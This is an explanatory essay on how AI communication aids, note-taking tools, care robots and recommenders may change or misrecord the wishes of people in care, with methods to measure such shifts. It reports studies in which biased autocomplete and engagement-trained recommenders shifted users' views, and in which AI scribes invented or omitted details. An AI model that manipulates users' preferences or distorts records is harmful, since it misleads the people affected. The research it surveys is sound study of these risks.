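Aids for people who can't speak, or can't speak clearly, include symbol boards and keyboards operated with the eyes or a single switch. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that people ordinarily speak at over 150 words a minute, but communicate at about 2 with some text-based aids. At 2 words a minute, "I would rather have my bath in the evening than the morning" takes six minutes to type, compared with about five seconds to say.

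Language models can save much of this work. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites research in which word prediction allowed speeds of up to 30 words a minute. It also describes aids that expand abbreviations. With one, the user types only the first letter of each word, and another turns a single word into a full sentence, using the conversation so far and background information about the user.

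The less a person types, the more of the sentence comes from the model. Someone visiting a care home with her daughter might type the initials i, w, t, s and h, which fit both "I want to stay here" and "I want to stay home". *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (2022) warns of errors that seriously misrepresent the speaker, for instance about her health, and of near misses that get the content across but leave her feeling that the words aren't hers. It suggests offering several expansions and having the user confirm one before the device says it aloud.

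Confirmation should catch "stay here" when the user meant "stay home". It protects less well against a phrase that is nearly right, because rejecting the phrase means more typing. Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept longer predictions more readily, and suggest that an aid could offer more of them as fatigue sets in. That would save users effort when they most need the help, but what they accepted would then depend partly on how tired they were. An aid that learned from a user's past messages would also learn from sentences it had suggested.

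In an early study, *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 people who use communication aids try live suggestions from a language model. Participants used the suggestions to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but felt it was important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) describes users of these aids as enthusiastic but cautious, with some worried about "undermining autonomy".

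Listeners may also discount a sincere wish because it was expressed with an aid. Frisch and colleagues point out that listeners may wrongly think the AI controls the message. AssistiveWare, a company that makes communication software, reports in *Let's look before we leap* that users share this worry. A social worker who doubts that "I don't want to live with my son" is the woman's own sentence may leave it out of the notes, which would again make the record wrong.

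It is hard to tell how often aids alter what people mean. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants a phrase to copy and count the errors, but in ordinary life only the user knows what she meant to say. A low correction rate could mean that the suggestions were accurate or that correcting them was too much work. Frisch and colleagues propose that users review logs of their own messages and rate how accurate the AI-assisted ones were. Their paper proposes methods and does not report a trial, and reviewing logs also takes energy.

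### Whether suggestions change the writer's mind

Suggested wording might also change the wish itself. In that case, correcting the record would not be enough, because the person would sincerely endorse the altered version.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

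Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a 1-to-5 scale, even when they did not accept its suggestions. Most did not notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes.

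Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. This explanation works less well for people whose views shifted even though they didn't accept the suggested text. Perhaps reading a suggestion while composing a sentence is enough to influence the writer's thinking.

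The participants were not people in care, and they were writing about public issues on which many may have had no firm opinion. A woman who has bathed in the evening for 60 years is unlikely to change her mind because of a suggested phrase. She might be easier to sway on a question she has never faced, such as whether to move into a care home. The researchers also biased their assistants on purpose, whereas a communication aid might be only slightly biased, for instance by suggesting "I'm fine, thank you" before "that hurts". But someone who types two words a minute has more reason to rely on suggestions than the participants had. Researchers would need to run similar experiments with users of communication aids to learn which of these differences matters most.

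### Software that takes the notes

Social workers in Britain increasingly use software to write down what people say they want. The software records a conversation, transcribes it and summarises it under set headings. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that carried out 39 interviews about these tools, mostly with social workers.

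Most of the social workers were enthusiastic, and some had regained their evenings. But in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described serious errors. One draft record mentioned suicidal thoughts that nobody had raised in the conversation, though the social worker caught the error. Some social workers checked every line and saved no time, while others read the text through in about two minutes. None of them thought their own records still contained errors, but some worried about their colleagues' records. Nobody knows how common such errors are, because councils mostly evaluate the time saved.

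Bruff also noted that these tools can perform worse for people with speech impediments or accents, whose wishes may already be hard for staff to follow. Paul Boyer, a Californian psychotherapist quoted in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), finds that his employer's note-taking software misses tone. In a care assessment, "I suppose I could try the day centre" may be a yes or a polite no, depending on how the person says it.

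Tests of AI medical note-takers suggest that omissions are common. *The AI Scribe Illusion*, a post on the opinion blog Trust the Evidence, reports that Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 approved systems. Seventeen left out key mental health details in at least one test, and nine invented information. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, officials replied that they had no reports of patient harm and that doctors must review the notes. The lack of reports is weak reassurance about omissions, because people can't report what they haven't noticed is missing.

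The tools may also affect how much time people have to talk. A pilot in Swindon cut the average conversation in a statutory care assessment from an hour and a half to 30 minutes, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Much of the lost hour may have been typing and repetition. But some people take a while to say what is bothering them, and the time saved doesn't show whether they still did so in the shorter conversations. The guidance, published in November 2026, covers professional oversight but is not legally binding.

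*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,102 carers in England to read about a man or woman called Alex, whose social worker typed notes by hand, used AI and checked its summary, or used AI without checking its summary. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

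| The process… | Notes by hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| let Alex express themselves | 73 | 65 | 52 |
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

Alex's conversation was the same in both AI versions of the imagined case, and only what the social worker did afterwards differed. But carers who read the unchecked version were less likely to think Alex had been able to express themselves. They seem to have counted an accurate record as part of being heard. The carers were judging fairness in an imagined case, so their answers can't show which notes would be most accurate. Only about 10 percent of the carers had had a needs assessment of their own.

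### What summaries leave out

Even if the transcript is perfect, a manager may read only the summary. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tests whether language models summarise the same facts differently for men and women. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions at six maximum lengths. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019.

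Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries contained roughly 5 percent more words about physical health and 8 percent more about mental health for men than for women. One man was described as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while his female counterpart was described as having "subsequent health complications".

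Some differences concerned what people wanted. In one pair of Gemma summaries, carers had been arriving late. The man's summary included that he enjoyed going out and that disruptions to his routine could be a problem, while the woman's included that the agency usually fixed such issues promptly. In another pair, T5 described the man as reluctant to accept cream for a rash, but described the woman as abusive and wrote that she "occasionally refuses care". Both facts may have been in the notes, but a manager would respond to them very differently, since the man might just need another cream.

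The models rarely invented anything. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's summaries for men and women differed mainly because it left things out of the women's. A social worker who checks a summary by looking for false statements could miss these omissions, and each summary might seem acceptable until someone compared it with its pair. Parker similarly says that mild but persistent gender bias is harder to spot than a plain error.

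Rickman did not test whether managers gave women less care after reading these summaries, though "complex medical history" plausibly sounds more urgent than "living in a town house". The notes were at most 500 words long, and the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how current tools behave. Llama 3's results show that this bias is avoidable. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. A council could use a similar method to check whether summaries keep people's wishes, by adding "she wants her bath in the evening" to test transcripts and counting how many summaries include it.

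### People whom nobody heard before

It is fairer to compare these tools with what people had without them, which was rarely a perfect record of their wishes. Without predicted phrases, someone who types two words a minute may be asked only yes-or-no questions, which limit her to wishes that somebody else has thought of, or a relative may answer for her. A suggested sentence that she can reject is probably a better guide to what she wants than a guess she never sees. In Marketplace's *How AI is helping people speak*, interviewee Sennott explains that prediction can speed up slow typists and may tire them less. Some aids predict symbols instead of words, so people who can't read can use them too.

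Social workers' own notes also leave things out, especially when written hours later. Parker accepts that a tool may do as well as an overstretched social worker, or better. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that records there had become more detailed and that staff felt more present in conversations when they weren't taking notes. Morgan introduced the tool and has reason to think well of it, but the council requires staff to edit every note.

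These benefits are greatest if the person can correct the result. Before the manager sees the summary, the social worker could read it back to the woman who likes an evening bath and ask her what is missing. She would only need to type "evening", which would take her about half a minute.

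## Finding out whether a system changed a preference

Even an accurate record of what residents want doesn't show why their preferences changed. Suppose a care home asks its residents whether they would like a machine to help them wash, installs one, and asks again six months later, when more of them say yes. To learn whether the machine changed what they want, the home would have to compare their new answers with the no-action baseline, the answers they would have given that same day if the machine had never been installed. Nobody can observe that baseline directly, because the machine was installed.

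A before-and-after survey uses people's first answers as a substitute for what they would have said later without the machine. This works only if those answers would otherwise have stayed the same. But over six months some residents fall, a favourite carer leaves, and some of the people surveyed die. In their study of the Hyodol doll, Lee and colleagues interviewed a single group before and after, so the study can't show how users' wishes would have developed without the doll.

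### How much answers change anyway

The Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory is a questionnaire about how important everyday matters are to nursing-home residents. Van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues gave it to 37 residents and 50 university students twice, five to seven days apart (*The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living*, 2014). Only 66 percent of the answers were exactly the same both times. When the researchers counted only whether someone rated something important or unimportant, 87 percent matched. The residents were about as consistent as the students. Answers about personal care were steadier than answers about leisure.

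*The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* (2018) reports on 255 residents of 28 American homes, interviewed twice, three months apart. Their answers matched exactly 59 percent of the time, and matched on important versus unimportant 82 percent of the time. So most of the disagreement seen over three months also appeared within a week in the smaller study. Few people revise what matters to them in a week, so much of this disagreement is probably noise, such as a bad mood or a different reading of "somewhat important". *Preferences for everyday living* (2018) did not detect more of this noise among residents with moderate cognitive impairment, in a sample of the same size.

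Noise is most misleading when a home repeats a question only to people who gave one particular answer. Suppose 100 residents decline a machine, and 13 percent of answers flip within a week for no lasting reason. If the home asks those 100 again, about 13 will accept, even if the home did nothing to change their minds. If it asked everyone again, people switching from yes to no would offset some of these acceptances.

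*The Stability of Nursing Home Residents' Ratings of Importance of Recreation Preferences* (Heid, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) followed 161 residents for a year. On 31 of 34 recreation items, fewer than a fifth of them switched between important and unimportant. One of the three exceptions was being around animals such as pets, so a study that gave residents a robot cat and found a year later that they cared more about animals would be especially hard to interpret without a comparison group. People may also have less settled preferences about washing machines for humans, which they have never tried, than about religion or pets.

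Wishes about medical treatment near the end of life have a longer research record. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. The time between interviews varied too much for the reviewers to calculate one overall rate. Stability also depends on the question asked. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people, who were interviewed at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24. While 61 percent were consistent about whether extending life was important, at least 80 percent were consistent about each of five other aims, including comfort and independence.

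*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) had a less reassuring result: in 10 of 25 more recent studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, and some studies interviewed people up to seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

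Noise alone would produce a pattern like that. If each new interview had a 13 percent chance of reversing the previous answer, 57 percent of people would have changed at least once by the seventh interview. The changes were also associated with hospital stays, distress and misunderstandings about prognosis, so they were not all noise. Still, anyone who studies a care system should interview the comparison group on the same schedule as the users.

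### When the scale changes its meaning

A comparison group is less help if living with a machine changes how users understand the questions. Health researchers met this problem when patients with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or even improving quality of life. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, traced this response shift to three sources. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give an example of each:

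- **Recalibration:** A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10. Then he has renal colic, learns how bad pain can get, and rates the same back pain 3.
- **Changed priorities:** After a car crash leaves someone with permanent motor problems, good relationships come to matter more to her quality of life than physical ability.
- **Changed meaning:** After a depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health, where she used to think of it as physical.

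Recalibration, changed priorities and changed meaning all complicate a comparison of quality-of-life scores. In a study of preferences, though, a change in priorities is part of what the researcher is looking for. If a woman now cares more about an unhurried wash than about doing it herself, her preference has changed, and statistically correcting for the shift would remove the finding. This fits Vanier and colleagues' definition, in which response shift occurs when a change in score is not fully explained by change in what the score is meant to measure. Recalibration and changed meaning are still errors. After six months with a machine, a resident who used to call being handed the soap "a lot of help" might call it "hardly any".

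The usual check for recalibration is the *then-test*. It dates from 1979, when people who had taken a course designed to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that it had done them good. The researchers suspected that the course had raised people's standards. They proposed asking participants, at the end, to rate again how they had been at the start:

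recalibration = original first rating − then-test rating

adjusted change = final rating − then-test rating

Both later ratings come from the same day, so the person presumably uses the same standard for both. But the then-test relies on her memory. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, tested how well the then-test works with 101 older patients in a Brisbane hospital, half of whom stayed longer than 38 days. Patients rated their health from 0 to 100 on admission and at discharge. At discharge they also took the then-test, and finally tried to recall their admission rating.

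| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Health on admission, rated on admission | 63.2 |
| Health at discharge | 72.5 |
| Health on admission, re-rated at discharge | 45.7 |
| What patients thought they had said on admission | 47.5 |

Plain subtraction gives an improvement of about 9 points, and the then-test gives 27. Patients believed their earlier rating had been 47.5, when it was actually about 63. If recalibration explained the gap, they should have remembered the rating correctly and now thought it too high. McPhail and Haines attribute much of the disagreement to faulty memory. On a second measure of health, the two methods differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 83 percent of patients before correcting for recall and 8 percent afterward.

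That drop probably overstates how much memory explains. The correction adds the difference between the recalled rating and the real one, so if a patient gives the same answer to both questions about the past, the result is exactly that of plain subtraction. Patients answered those questions one after the other, and many may not have distinguished how they had felt from what they had said. In either case, the then-test didn't isolate a change of standards. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, who would find the questions even harder.

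Expectations can also distort memory, so someone who expects a treatment to have helped may remember her earlier state as worse than it was. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 response shift methods and found none that was best. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a then-test study of knee-ligament surgery, acknowledges that no valid method yet separates recalibration from recall error, and disregards shifts of less than 10 points out of 100.

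A care home can avoid some of the difficulty by asking about a concrete choice. "Who should help you wash tomorrow, the machine or Maria?" leaves less room for recalibration than a scale from 1 to 5. The care home could also have residents rate the same written description of a fictional person's morning at each interview. Because the description stays the same, a change in a resident's rating may mean that her standards or priorities have changed. Someone could then read her old answer back to her and ask what has changed.

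### Fifteen points

Suppose the home does find a comparison group. Among users, the share who want machine help with washing rises from 30 to 55 percent. Among similar people without the machine, it rises from 30 to 40 percent. The change attributed to the system is

(55 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 15 percentage points.

The comparison group's 10-point change estimates what would have happened anyway, from causes such as worsening health or a shortage of staff. Subtracting it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, which is doubtful if the users volunteered for the machine and the others refused it. The result is also imprecise, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the final shares runs from about 1 to 29 points with 100 people in each group and from about 8 to 22 points with 400.

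Even a larger sample would not show why the 15-point difference appeared. In one home, the extra 15 residents in every 100 might have discovered that the machine is gentle and spares them being undressed by a stranger. In another, they might have stopped washing themselves and lost the ability. The figure would be the same in both homes, because subtraction removes what would have happened without the machine but leaves everything the machine caused, whether or not it was good for the residents.

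A third group of residents could try the machine for two days, which is long enough to learn what it is like but not to lose much ability. If 50 percent of them then wanted it, early learning could account for 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 would come from longer use, and might reflect slower learning, attachment or lost ability. Testing how well everyone still washes unaided would help tell these apart.

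Wishes can change that fast. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* describes an experiment with 183 members of Dutch choirs and music associations. After reading or watching stories about places to die, they felt more negative about dying at home and more positive about a hospice, though they had not become dependent on anything. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 14 older people in Winnipeg spent 48 hours with a robot designed to prompt reflection. They became less anxious about robots, but their intention to use one for a long time fell by more than a point. The study had no comparison group, but it suggests that a short trial can also put people off.

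### Designs that could separate the causes

| Design | What it can identify | What it may cost a frail person |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The total change the system causes | Months without a device she wanted |
| Staggered introduction | The same total, until the last group gets the system | A wait, with interviews during it |
| Planned withdrawal | Whether the wish outlasts the use | Distress and the loss of help |
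| Separate questions about liking and wanting | Whether the two move apart | A few more minutes of questions |
| A real alternative | Whether she wants this system or only what it provides | Disappointment if the alternative ends with the study |
| An independent interviewer | How much courtesy affects answers, if the supplier interviews some people for comparison | Personal questions from a stranger |

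Researchers already use random assignment to study care robots. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested the robotic seal PARO in group homes for people with dementia. The effect such a trial can identify depends on what the comparison group receives. An Australian trial listed in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* compared PARO with both usual care and a plush toy, so it could separate the robot's effect from the effect of having something soft to hold. *The CARESSES study protocol* describes a plan to give some residents a Pepper robot with software adapted to their culture, some a Pepper with limited software, and some no robot. The same design could show whether a robot with adaptive software changes people's preferences more than a simpler robot does.

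Random assignment can still break down among very frail people. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022) planned to introduce robot cats and dogs at staggered times in eight homes in Cornwall, England. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which began in January 2020, so they compared four homes that had the robots with four that were waiting for them. Over four months, psychiatric symptoms such as anxiety fell in the first group and rose in the second. The waiting homes were needed to estimate how residents would have fared without the robots during those months.

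But in the robot homes, 15 of the 41 residents who had agreed to take part died before the follow-up, compared with 5 of 42 in the waiting homes. The survivors in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. Bradwell and colleagues also measured symptoms, communication and loneliness, but not whether residents' wishes changed. Asking about those wishes would have added little to the trial's cost.

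A staggered introduction suits services that everyone will eventually get, because only the order is randomized. *Effectiveness of sensor monitoring in an occupational therapy rehabilitation program* describes such a trial for people recovering from hip fractures in six Dutch nursing homes. Each home starts with usual care, then adds coaching, then adds sensors, so the researchers can separate the effect of the sensors from that of the coaching. However, they measure different patients in each phase, so they could not track whether one person's wishes changed after the sensors were added. Once the last home has switched, no home is left for comparison, which is a serious drawback for studying dependence that takes years to develop.

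Taking the machine away for a planned period is the most informative way to tell whether users have learned what they prefer or become attached to the machine, but it is also the hardest on them. Distress at losing the machine has usually faded after a month, so still wanting it then is better evidence of learning than wanting it straight after the loss. Lost ability makes the result harder to interpret, because a woman who can no longer wash herself will want the machine back more. The Osaka researchers took back everyone's robot, which left no group that still had one for comparison. A better design would be to randomly choose who temporarily goes without the machine, interview both groups immediately and again some weeks later, and help those without it to practise doing the tasks themselves.

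After their own long deployment, Nagata and colleagues called for exit strategies that limit distress. A study could also pause only the functions that are safe to pause, such as a robot's conversation but not its fall alarm, and return the device to anyone who becomes very upset. Research may not justify even this kind of pause for someone like the nursing-home resident who screamed more after her robot was taken away.

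Asking about liking and wanting separately takes the least effort. Kirk and colleagues did this with members of the public who used a chatbot, and van Maris and colleagues measured attachment and acceptance separately in retirement villages. If a resident finds the questions too difficult, staff could note whether she enjoys the robot when it is on and, separately, whether she looks for it when it is put away.

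Fewer studies offer people a real alternative. Lee and colleagues let people choose only between keeping their dolls and having none. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* cites a study in which both PARO and a living dog led to more touching, eye contact and talk than usual care did. Such comparisons show how people respond to each, but not which they would choose. A home could offer users and non-users the same weekly choice between half an hour with the robot and half an hour with a volunteer. If users increasingly chose the robot and non-users did not, that would be evidence that living with the robot had changed users' preference for human company.

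Independence from the supplier is different from blinding, which means that interviewers don't know who has the device. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial with blinded assessors, and lists a company, Awakening Health, among the authors' affiliations. Blinding keeps an assessor's hopes from affecting a loneliness score, but an interviewer who asks "Would you like to keep the robot?" has to know that the resident has one. That interviewer should have no stake in the answer, and should tell the resident so. Some people with speech difficulties will still need a familiar listener in the room.

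### Estimating the change from usage logs

Companies that run adaptive systems may not need to interview anyone to look for changes, because they have logs of what the system offered and what people chose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a method for software that shows people lists of items:

1. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Describe each person's current preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another, x. The chance that she picks an item is proportional to (the item's share of the list) × exp(β x·u), where x·u measures how well the two match and β how consistently she picks what she likes.
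2. Train a model on past lists and choices. From her history, it estimates her next preferences, and the training rewards estimates that predict her next choice.
3. Simulate her future under a new system. The model draws a list, simulates her choice, adds both to her history, estimates her preferences again, and repeats.
4. Do the same for a system that offers items at random, and treat the result as the baseline.

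At each step, the method scores her choice by the preferences she has under the system and by those she would have had under the baseline. The sum of the differences measures the influence:

influence = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ(system) − xₜ·uₜ(baseline)]

Real preferences can't be observed, so Carroll and colleagues studied preference change in simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. A system trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users ended up with, but −1.09 by their baseline preferences, meaning those they would have had without the system's influence. When the training also gave weight to users' initial and baseline preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. Engagement was somewhat lower with the second system, but users chose things that also suited their baseline preferences.

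Those figures use the simulation's true rules. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated the first system with their learned model instead, they estimated its baseline score at 2.05 rather than −1.09. The model still ranked the first system below the second, so it would help in choosing between them. But a company that looked only at the first system's estimate would have concluded that users' uninfluenced selves mildly approved of it.

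In care, the weakest assumption is the one about choices. A woman who lets a robot dress her every morning may prefer its help or may no longer be able to do up the buttons herself, and the rule treats both as preference. The method therefore can't separate learning from dependence any better than the 15-point calculation can. It also needs logs from systems that behaved in varied ways, because logs from a robot that always makes the same offer show little about how its user would respond to different offers.

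The baseline also needs to change. Comparing the usual robot with one that suggests activities at random could show how the choice of suggestions affects someone, but not how having a robot does, because a robot is present in both cases. For that, the company would need data on people without a robot, which its logs don't contain because they begin on the day the robot arrives.

Logs from care are also scarce and unreliable. Much of what the RoBoHoN robots recorded was television, and Nagata and colleagues lost access to their interaction logs for technical and privacy reasons when they switched to the commercial model partway through the 18 months. With a few dozen users, a model of this kind could at best flag a user whose choices had changed abruptly, so that someone could visit and ask why.

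## Which preferences should count after a person has changed

Knowing how a system changed someone's wishes doesn't settle which of those wishes to act on. Suppose a woman tells the staff of her new care home that she most wants people to talk to. At first her daughter visits twice a week and a volunteer comes on Thursdays. Then the daughter moves to another city, the volunteer comes less and less, and the home gives the woman a talking robot. A year later she says she prefers the robot to visitors. The home now has money for a new visiting scheme, and its manager has to decide whether to include her.

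If he goes by what she says now, she keeps the robot and someone else gets the visitor. If he goes by what she said when she arrived, he sends her company she has told him she doesn't want.

### The fox and the grapes

The best-known reason for distrusting her new answer comes from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), the book that made "adaptive preference" a standard term, takes its title from the fable. Its title chapter uses the fox to challenge the form of utilitarianism on which policy should simply give people what they want, which implies that he loses nothing if the grapes are kept from him. He thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so the chapter concludes that his preferences can't easily justify keeping them from him. Likewise, if the woman stopped wanting visitors because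 they stopped coming, her answer is a poor justification for leaving her out of the scheme.

In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton draws out two objections to satisfying adapted wishes. First, if people adapted to everything, their wishes would give no guidance, because residents would come to want whatever the home provided, whether visitors, a robot or nothing at all. Second, the fox would still have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

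Elster does not object to people changing their wishes on purpose. Someone who knows that a thing is out of reach may teach herself to want something else, which he calls *character planning*. The fox's wishes instead change through a drive that works "behind his back". Elster says character planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while foxes tend to lower their opinion of what they can't, often by more than they need to. A resident who says she has grown fond of the robot sounds like a planner, and one who says her visitors only ever talked about themselves sounds like the fox, though she may be describing them accurately.

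Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the fox's preference lacks authority but finds Elster's explanation circular. Elster says such preferences aren't autonomous, but he defines autonomous desires as those left after removing the ones that arose in bad ways, and he counts sour grapes as one of those ways. The fault also can't be that the process is unconscious, since hardly anyone decides to become hungry or sleepy.

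Colburn proposes a narrower fault, *covert influence*. A preference has a covert explanation if the explanation would no longer be correct once the person knew about it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If they learn about the advertisements, they must either find their own reason for wanting it or see the desire as an intrusion. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing the grapes are sour while knowing he believes it only because they are out of reach.

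The staff could try telling the woman that she began to prefer the robot a few months after her daughter moved, and asking what she makes of that. She might say that she knows, and decided to make the best of it, which is character planning. She might say that it hadn't occurred to her, and that she would like the visits back. Or she might say that the move may have influenced her, but that she likes the robot because it is never in a hurry. She would then have a reason for her preference that doesn't depend on how it began.

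The last answer is the hardest to interpret because people are good at finding reasons after the fact. The test also misses some problems. A woman who knowingly resigned herself to the robot passes it completely, even though she still has no visitors.

### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have adjusted to having too little. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, recounts his example from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows were malnourished more often than widowers and had more of the resulting illnesses. Yet only 2.5 percent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers. A government that allocated healthcare by people's own reports would have treated the men first.

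The widows may have felt just as bad and kept the word "ill" for something worse, so these figures don't show that they were content. Either way, their answers were a poor guide to who needed a doctor. Sen concluded that public policy should look at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are really able to do and be. In the care home, the manager would ask whether the woman could have an unhurried conversation with another person if she wanted one. She can't, so her satisfaction is no reason to leave her out of the scheme.

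Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the capability approach with Sen, thinks that what a person has come to prefer matters more than how she came to prefer it. Adults who have stopped hoping to become great opera singers have adapted, often without noticing, and are usually better for it. But Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes a woman who saw her husband's violence as just part of being a wife. Nussbaum argues that a preference to put up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference to protect oneself from it.

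Nussbaum uses a list of central capabilities to tell good preferences from bad ones. The list includes bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments, and human company plausibly belongs on it. But the list covers what people should have the chance to do, and they may decline. Begon gives the example of a monk who sees the value of sex but chooses to go without it. Following Nussbaum's approach therefore means offering the woman visits and leaving her free to refuse them.

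It is less clear what to do about someone who says that human company has no part in a good life for her. As Begon notes, the approach seems circular here. People with reliable preferences help decide what goes on the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on it. If a resident has preferred her own company since childhood, the theory could discount her opinion because she disagrees with it.

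Begon avoids part of this difficulty by distinguishing two ways in which a preference can be unreliable. It may be a poor guide to what is good for the person, as the fox's is, or a poor guide to what others owe her. A preference can be unreliable in one of these ways but not the other. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that a widow who gives her food to her children may be acting rationally, because she cares about them more than herself or will need them to look after her later. She may know her own interests perfectly well, but her choice gives nobody a reason to put her behind the widowers in the queue for a doctor. Similarly, the woman may be right that the robot suits her, given the life she now has, but her answer is weak evidence of how much human company the home owes its residents. The manager can then include her in the scheme without telling her, or thinking, that she is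 confused.

### Would she change her mind?

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader treats a preference as suspect if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after thinking it over and living in better conditions. Khader sees a suspect preference as a reason to talk to the person and widen her options, rather than to overrule her.

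If the woman eats with other residents and likes the robot in the evenings, her preference seems compatible with flourishing and the inquiry can stop there. If she speaks to nobody else all week, the home has more reason to worry. It could test Khader's prediction by sending the same volunteer every week for six weeks, leaving the robot where it is, and asking her again. A single visit from a stranger would not be a fair test, because she gave up the company of people she knew.

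But the staff have to decide in advance that a life with visitors is better. After six weeks with a kind volunteer, the woman might want visits because she has become attached to him, much as she became attached to the robot. Someone who thought robots were better company could withdraw the visitors instead and report that residents eventually came to prefer the robots. Nussbaum makes a similar point about educational videos that an organisation of self-employed women in India made to widen women's sense of their options. She argues that we call the resulting change progress because we already value self-respect and economic independence, and we would not call it progress if the videos had taught women to stay indoors.

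Some assumption about what is good for people therefore seems unavoidable. The assumption matters less if the woman has both the visitor and the robot during the trial, because she can then choose with recent experience of each. If she still prefers the robot, the staff should take that as evidence that their assumption was wrong about her.

### In defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that many adapted preferences are reasonable. People often fit their wishes to their talents, income and health, and a life spent wanting the unavailable would be miserable. While nobody was visiting the woman, longing for visitors would have made her unhappy without bringing any. Bruckner would consider her preference worth satisfying if she endorses it when she thinks it over, even though it began as an adjustment to what she could get.

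Counting the preferences a resident endorses on reflection gives her the authority that many people will feel she should have. But what she endorses may itself be the result of adaptation. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife raised to be obedient doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she wanted to. On reflection she sides with obedience, although her reluctance may be the more independent part of her. Similarly, a resident who learned as a girl never to be a nuisance might endorse the robot because it saves everyone trouble, yet brighten whenever someone stops at her door. It is also hard to say how much reflection is enough, since a quick question over tea is too little and nobody can consider every life they might have led.

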